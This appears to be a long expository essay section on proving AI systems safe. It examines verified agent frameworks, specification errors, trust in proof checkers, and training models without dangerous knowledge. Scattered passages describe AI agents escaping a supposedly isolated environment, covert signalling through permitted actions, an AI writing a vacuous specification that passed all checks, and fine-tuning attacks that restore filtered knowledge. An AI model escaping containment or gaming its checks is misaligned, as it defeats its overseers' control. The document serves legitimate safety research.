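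In their paper's title, Tegmark and Omohundro call their programme the only path to controllable AI, and they argue for this using Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem states that whatever is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

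For a closed machine with finitely many states, the first part of this is right, because a complete list of the states it can reach would amount to a proof. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the list may be too long to write down. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody will ever have a proof short enough to use. If the axioms describe the world incompletely, they may also allow violations that never happen. The argument gives a reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it does not show that systems without them will fail.

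### Leaving the AI unproved

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the software around an AI rather than the AI itself. An AI agent acts through a framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file. In their proof, they assume nothing about the AI's intelligence or aims. The AI may make any request, and the framework must behave properly in every case.

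At each step, the framework is in a state s, the AI requests an action a, an event e crosses the boundary to the outside, and the framework moves to a state s′. Let Π(s, a, e, s′) mean that the step obeys the safety policy. The theorem has two main premises:

- A simplified model of the framework obeys its policy for every possible sequence of requests.
- Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the simplified one, and whenever the simplified step is safe, so is the detailed one.

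Π(s, a, e, s′) therefore holds at every step of the detailed model, for any AI. The proof is by induction. The two models start in matching states and each step keeps them matched, so every run of the detailed model matches a run of the simplified model, which is known to be safe.

This also deals with HaltHarm, because the framework only has to recognize the harmful request when it comes, not predict whether T will stop and the request will follow. Recognizing it is easy if the request is named HarmHumans, but not if it is an ordinary-looking email that persuades someone to do something dangerous.

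Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny can also translate the verified code into Python for actual use.

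The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney say that it does not cover direct calls to Python, bugs in the operating system or hardware faults, and that their model leaves out concurrency, side channels and timing. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to cover some of these gaps. But sandboxes have flaws too, and Moon and Varshney mention one in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. In July 2026, AI agents under test left an environment that people had believed was isolated.

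The policy also cannot detect whether a message is true or manipulative. As with an oracle's permitted answers, the agent's choice among permitted actions can carry information to anyone who sees it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney note that the guarantee nearly disappears if one permitted action is to run any command.

### When the specification is wrong

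A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but people may have specified the wrong thing. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says that each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. An agent that reads files can fail at any of these gaps.

| Gap | How the agent could fail | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
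| Between what people want and the specification | The approved folder contains a file of passwords | Somebody asking what the rule was for |
| Between the specification and the implementation | The compiler translates verified code incorrectly | Testing the finished program, or verifying the compiler |
| Between the implementation and reality | A hardware fault changes the name of the file | Physical tests and monitoring |

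Moon and Varshney found a specification error in their own experiments. One test program had effects that matched no entry in their template of safety rules. When the AI that wrote the specification had access to the program's code, it responded to the mismatch by leaving an entry blank. The rule then required every item on an empty list to be approved, a condition that is always met because the list has no items. The specification left the relevant actions unmonitored, yet it passed all three of their quality checks and Dafny verified it.

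The AI did better when it could not see the code, because it then had to express the program's effects in the template's terms. Moon and Varshney had hidden the code for a different reason, to stop the AI from writing a rule that merely described what the program already did. They say that the mutual information between the rule and the code is zero by construction, conditional on the interface, the template and the model's weights. The condition on the weights matters because PocketFlow dates from 2024, and if its code was in the AI's training data, the weights may already contain some of it.

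Errors are also common where verified software interacts with unverified software. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about other parts, such as the operating system, and from errors in specifications and verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs had eliminated a difficult class of mistakes, but the systems could still crash or return wrong results.

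Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the gap between symbols and the physical world is decisive. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out failures caused by bugs in the program, but it could not show that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

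He then considers Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesizers. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating several years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body, and researchers at Google had needed years to map about a millionth of one brain.

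A reader objected that this attacks a stronger proposal than the one its supporters make. The supporters also suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. This is much more feasible, because checking a DNA sequence against a list means comparing strings of letters, and people can prove that a program does that correctly. However, such a proof would not rule out the synthesizer making a dangerous virus that is not on the list, and a superintelligence might design one.

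A proof about a synthesizer can be correct and still not describe the machine in the laboratory, which, as Dickson points out, may have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a rarely used instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor in a chip and eventually opens a back door. They propose provably secure manufacturing and sensors that detect tampering, but these measures would need models of factories and sensors, and those models could also be incomplete. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about safety proofs that include a model of the world, saying that they move the problem to whether the model is accurate.

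These objections are strong against a promise that an AI will never harm anyone, but weaker against a promise that a program will never read files outside one folder, provided that the operating system and hardware work. This is a difficulty for AI safety because people would like the promise about harm, but the promise about files is much easier to prove.

### Can people trust the proof itself?

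A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found an average of about one critical bug a year in Coq, the checker that confirmed the busy beaver result. A critical bug can make the checker accept a false theorem. Such bugs have rarely undermined published mathematics, because an honest mathematician is unlikely to need the false step that the bug allows. A hostile superintelligence would look for that step.

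A small checker reduces the danger. People can read 300 lines of code carefully, write several independent checkers, and run them on different kinds of chip. Dafny is harder to inspect because it relies on an automatic solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Moon and Varshney list Dafny's verifier and compiler among the things their users have to trust. A deliberate attack on Dafny is less likely in their design because the AI that acts through the framework does not write the proofs, though other AI models do.

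The axioms could be flawed even if the checker is perfect. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. This applies to ZF, the set theory that Alice's oracle uses. A stronger system can prove ZF consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger system.

If ZF contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement. An AI that found the contradiction could write a valid proof that its own code was safe even if it wasn't, and a correctly working proof checker would accept it. Mathematicians have used ZF for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that there isn't one, but not a proof. So even people who trust only limits that no discovery could remove are relying partly on experience, as people who trust physics do.

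Many safety claims are sure to be true if they are proved in a consistent system. Suppose a system proves that a deterministic program never prints a certain password, but the program does print it at step 5,000 on some input. Writing out those 5,000 steps would give a proof, in the same system, that the program prints the password, so the system would be inconsistent. Proofs about simple programs can also use axioms much weaker than those of ZF, and weaker axioms are less likely to hide a contradiction. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, although he had to use a principle that arithmetic cannot prove.

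Gödel's theorem also yields a safe program that a ZF-based checker can never approve. The program searches through all proofs in ZF and prints a password if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the program never prints the password, but a proof of this in ZF would amount to a proof of ZF's own consistency. The checker therefore has to reject the program, which does no harm because nobody needs it.

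The limit is a bigger problem for an AI that designs its own successors. The comment on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* mentions Löb's theorem, under which a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An AI that reasons in one system therefore cannot prove in that system that everything its successor proves in the same system is true. It might give each successor a weaker system, but if this continued indefinitely, the successors would lose some of their ability to prove things. Designers can avoid the problem by having a fixed checker examine a separate proof for each action, as long as the AI cannot replace the checker.

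## Language models trained without dangerous material

A verified framework limits what an AI can do, but not what it knows. Developers can try to limit its knowledge by choosing its training data. The closest real tests of this idea involve language models. Several teams have removed a sensitive subject from a model's training text and measured what the model could still do. People wrote the remaining text too, so it fails the equal-likelihood condition that davidad set for his deterministic program. These experiments can therefore show how ignorant a model is in practice, but they cannot prove that it has received no information.

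### Metering what a system learns

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), imagines that developers have an AI that can build better AI systems, but nobody understands how it works. He would ask it for the smallest program that can still learn any subject when taught. Making the program small would remove whatever it does not need for learning, such as vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. Infants show that this is possible, since they start with no words and can learn any language.

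People would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject and control all the information they gave it, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. After each task, they could reset the copy to its saved state so it would not accumulate information from the questions it received. In his example of an engineering system, one specialist talks to the user, another turns the conversation into a physical specification, and others design and test the product. Only the specialist that talks to the user needs to know much about human language.

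The counting bound supports part of this, since a learner described in a million bits cannot hold more than a million bits about anything. But nobody knows how small a general learner could be, and it is hard to tell what a system could infer from the facts it receives. Drexler thinks the limits are sometimes clear. For instance, no one could guess a dictionary without data, since it might be in English, Chinese or Klingon. For informal knowledge about the world, however, he warns that the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He adds that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with unrestricted abilities.

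### A model that missed part of biology

Language models learn from far more text than Drexler's specialists would. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One model learned from unfiltered text, while the others learned from text from which the researchers had tried to remove a sensitive area of biology. The tests covered harmless facts related to biological threats, so the results concern a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

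The researchers built the filter from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on the sensitive topics. A program searched every training document and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. It flagged about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, while a weaker version kept those that a small classifier labeled harmless. Every version added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

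| Test | No filter | Strong filter throughout | Strong filter, then weak filter in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

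Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the two biology tests. The multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret, because a model can often pick the right answer by its form. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other format, the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance in this format.

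A score at chance still doesn't prove that a model knows none of the answers. That test had 1,076 questions, so luck alone could move the score by two or three percentage points. A model that knew about 10 of the answers and guessed the rest would score 25.7 percent on average, and slightly bad luck could bring that down to 24.4 percent. The filter was also imperfect. In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones, and at that rate about 2,000 out of 100,000 would get through. Roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

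### Training the knowledge back in

Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone train the models further, a process called fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the sensitive topics, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Earlier protections that developers had added to finished models usually failed within several hundred steps.

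The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The paper predicts that attackers will find good training text harder to get than computing power. The sensitive papers came with a set of benchmarks and datasets that cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a small group, but it is a practical limit that more money would remove.

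Filtered models could use the missing facts without fine-tuning when the prompt included them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. Given the summary, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed facts about a subject but left the models' general ability to read and reason about it.

A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a chosen subject comes up, was better at blocking this. Models with this protection resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien has warned in a forum post that companies may be wrongly treating filtering as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering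 to stop working as models improve.

A model trained without dangerous material can still receive it through the prompt or a connected search tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, lists retrieval tools among the reasons changes to training can give only limited guarantees. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could look up the facts directly, so the model would offer little extra help. That reply is reasonable if the danger is a person misusing the model, but it does not help if the danger is the AI itself, because an AI agent with a search tool can look up what it needs for its own plans.

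The team also tried adding false documents about the sensitive topics to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false texts still taught the models enough about the subject's style to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

Filtering out facts also does not make a model behave well. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or complying with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. A filtered model might therefore lack the knowledge to carry out a particular harm but still attempt it.

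### Finer filters and removable parts

Anthropic tested filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered the model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing (5.8 of 8.7 points). The researchers found no significant loss in the other subjects they tested, and left the effect of fine-tuning to later work.

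A classifier that does well on test documents may not work as well on real training data. Chen and colleagues found that a large language model following written rules was the best of their classifiers at telling harmful from harmless test documents. But when they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the newly trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. They think the artificial test documents may have differed too much from real web pages.

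Discarding whole documents also removes harmless sentences, and it misses short dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

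They report that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered one with about one 7,000th of the training computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the gap was only about 30-fold. Both gaps grew with the size of the model. The 7,000-fold gap is large but finite, so the filtered model had still learned something about medical text.

Another approach keeps the sensitive text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which documents labelled as sensitive update only designated parameters, which developers can later remove. When researchers used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it achieved a better balance between removing biology and preserving other knowledge than filtering did. Unlabelled sensitive documents also mostly changed the designated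 parameters, so the method could tolerate some labelling mistakes.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. Each layer of the network has a large general part and a small module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text labelled as virology, the general part can help predict the next token, but only the virology module is updated. After training, developers can delete that module or keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

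Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task, and nobody had tried the method on a frontier model. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

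GRAM does not appear to provide the noninterference that Goguen and Meseguer defined. It keeps labeled virology texts from changing the general part directly, but it switches modules on at random during training, which would let a module's contents affect what the general part learns. Any virology text without the right label would also change the general part directly. The results show that little knowledge remains after a module is removed, but they do not prove that none does.

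### What unlearning can certify

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. This would be far cheaper than training a new model, but current methods seem mostly to suppress the knowledge. Anthropic reports that in the GRAM experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning easily restored what an unlearning method had hidden. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking rapidly became ineffective when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the sensitive topics.

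All of these findings are measurements. Certified unlearning offers a proof, but of something different. Chuan Guo and colleagues gave a standard definition in 2020, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Let A be a training method that involves some randomness, D the training data, x the record to remove, and U the unlearning method. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires

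e^(−ε) ≤ P(U(A(D), D, x) is in T) / P(A(D without x) is in T) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator describes a model that learned from x and then unlearned it, and the denominator describes one that never saw x. If ε is small, the two procedures produce any given kind of model with nearly the same probability, so an observer can hardly tell which procedure the developers used.

Guo and colleagues proved that they could do this for linear models, which make predictions from weighted sums. Their method calculates a correction that removes nearly all of the record's influence, and random noise added during training hides the rest. The proof applies only when the training problem has a single best solution, which is not the case for large language models. Versions for neural networks need further assumptions or more noise.

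A model can have a perfect unlearning certificate and still retain the knowledge. Suppose a program fits a straight line to the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8) and finds y = 2x. Fitting again from scratch without the last point gives the same line. An unlearning method that does nothing therefore meets the definition with ε = 0, yet the model still predicts 8 when x is 4.

The definition can even guarantee that a model retains knowledge after unlearning. Let T be the set of models that answer a certain question correctly, and suppose that a model trained without the record would be in T with probability 0.9. If ε is 0.1, the unlearned model is in T with probability at least 0.9 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.81. The definition still suits a patient who wants a hospital to remove the influence of her record, but certified unlearning cannot guarantee more ignorance than training on filtered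 data would have produced.

### Facts that no document states

How much a filtered model knows depends partly on what it can work out from the documents that remain. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of inference with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on statements of the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". Afterwards the model could identify the place as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

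The distances are enough to identify the city. Paris is about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, and that distance alone places the city somewhere on a large circle. The distance from Berlin, about 880 kilometres, narrows this to two points, and the distance from Rome shows which one is correct. Each document looks harmless, and a filter that searched for the code name next to the word "Paris" would delete none of them.

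Suppose the place was equally likely to be any of 1,024 cities, so that the secret X has an entropy of 10 bits. If the remaining documents D′ contain enough distances to identify it, no uncertainty is left and

I(X;D′) = H(X) − H(X|D′) = 10 − 0 = 10 bits.

Deleting every explicit statement of the answer has removed no information. To bring the mutual information to zero, developers would also have to delete or alter the distances and anything else that depended on which city it was. Nobody can trace all such connections in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents.

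The experiment shows that real models sometimes learn what, according to the calculation, an ideal reasoner could. In other experiments, a model trained on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and one trained on pairs of numbers could describe the function that connected them. But Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. The models had already been trained on text about real cities, so the city experiment did not test whether they could reconstruct an entire missing subject.

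A model can also learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents, a few of which contained short passages of French. Rathi and Radford recall that people could still get it to show some basic French. This is one reason they filter tokens. They tried letting the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and they also tried replacing those tokens with a blank marker. A blank can still leave a clue, because the surrounding sentence may show what sort of word belongs there.

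In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that text can carry information from one model to another even when a human reader would find nothing in it to remove. In *Subliminal Learning*, they instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

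The team also proved, under simplified conditions, that one sufficiently small training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second model away from the first when both start from the same parameters. The work concerns a preference rather than a scientific fact, but it shows why inspecting documents one by one is a poor way to establish that they carry no information.

Filtering could become more or less effective as models get larger. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at working out facts that no document stated. The filtering experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, so they do not show which effect would dominate at that scale.

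### Claiming that a system does not know

Developers increasingly present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims that safety cases make. One type is the "knowledge-limited" claim that a model cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain. They count this as an intrinsic limit, one that depends on the model itself, whereas cutting off the model's internet access would be an outside control.

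Almost no useful model could satisfy this claim if it is taken literally. A model that knows two prices can infer their total, even if the total isn't in its training text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would no longer satisfy the claim once someone put a missing fact in the prompt. A more defensible claim would specify the subject, exclude search tools and supplied documents, and state how much fine-tuning the model must withstand.

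Lee and colleagues say that claims about limited capabilities need to be supported by inspecting the relevant mechanisms or by having people try to break the claimed limits. They describe the argument that a system is safe because of an intrinsic limit as deductive. For a filtered language model, however, the deduction would start from measurements, so the conclusion could be no more certain than those measurements.

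| Evidence | Proof or measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A count of the bits a learner contains and receives | Proof | Which facts those bits concern |
| The filter's success on labelled documents | Measurement | Unfamiliar wording, and facts that no document states |
| Scores at chance without supplied documents | Measurement | Facts outside the test, and answers the model withholds |
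| Slow relearning under fine-tuning | Measurement | A better attack |
| Certified unlearning | Proof, under its assumptions | What a model trained without the data would know |
| A failure to infer a planted fact | Measurement | Other facts, and more capable models |

Inspecting a sample of the filtered text would help, but it cannot show that the filter removed every sensitive document. If inspectors read 10,000 randomly chosen documents and find no sensitive ones, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 documents are sensitive. In a collection of 400 million, that could still mean about 120,000 sensitive documents.

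Resistance to fine-tuning is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low test score, because a capable model might withhold answers it could give. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether. But O'Brien's team acknowledges that its own attacks can only set a minimum on what an attacker could recover.

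Developers could adapt the city experiment to test directly whether a model can infer facts deleted from its training data. They would choose a harmless fact, delete every document that stated it, train a model on the rest, including the indirect evidence, and ask it about the fact. If the model answered correctly, it would show that deleting explicit statements was not enough for facts of that kind. If it failed, they would have evidence about that model and that fact, but a more capable model trained on the same documents might still succeed.
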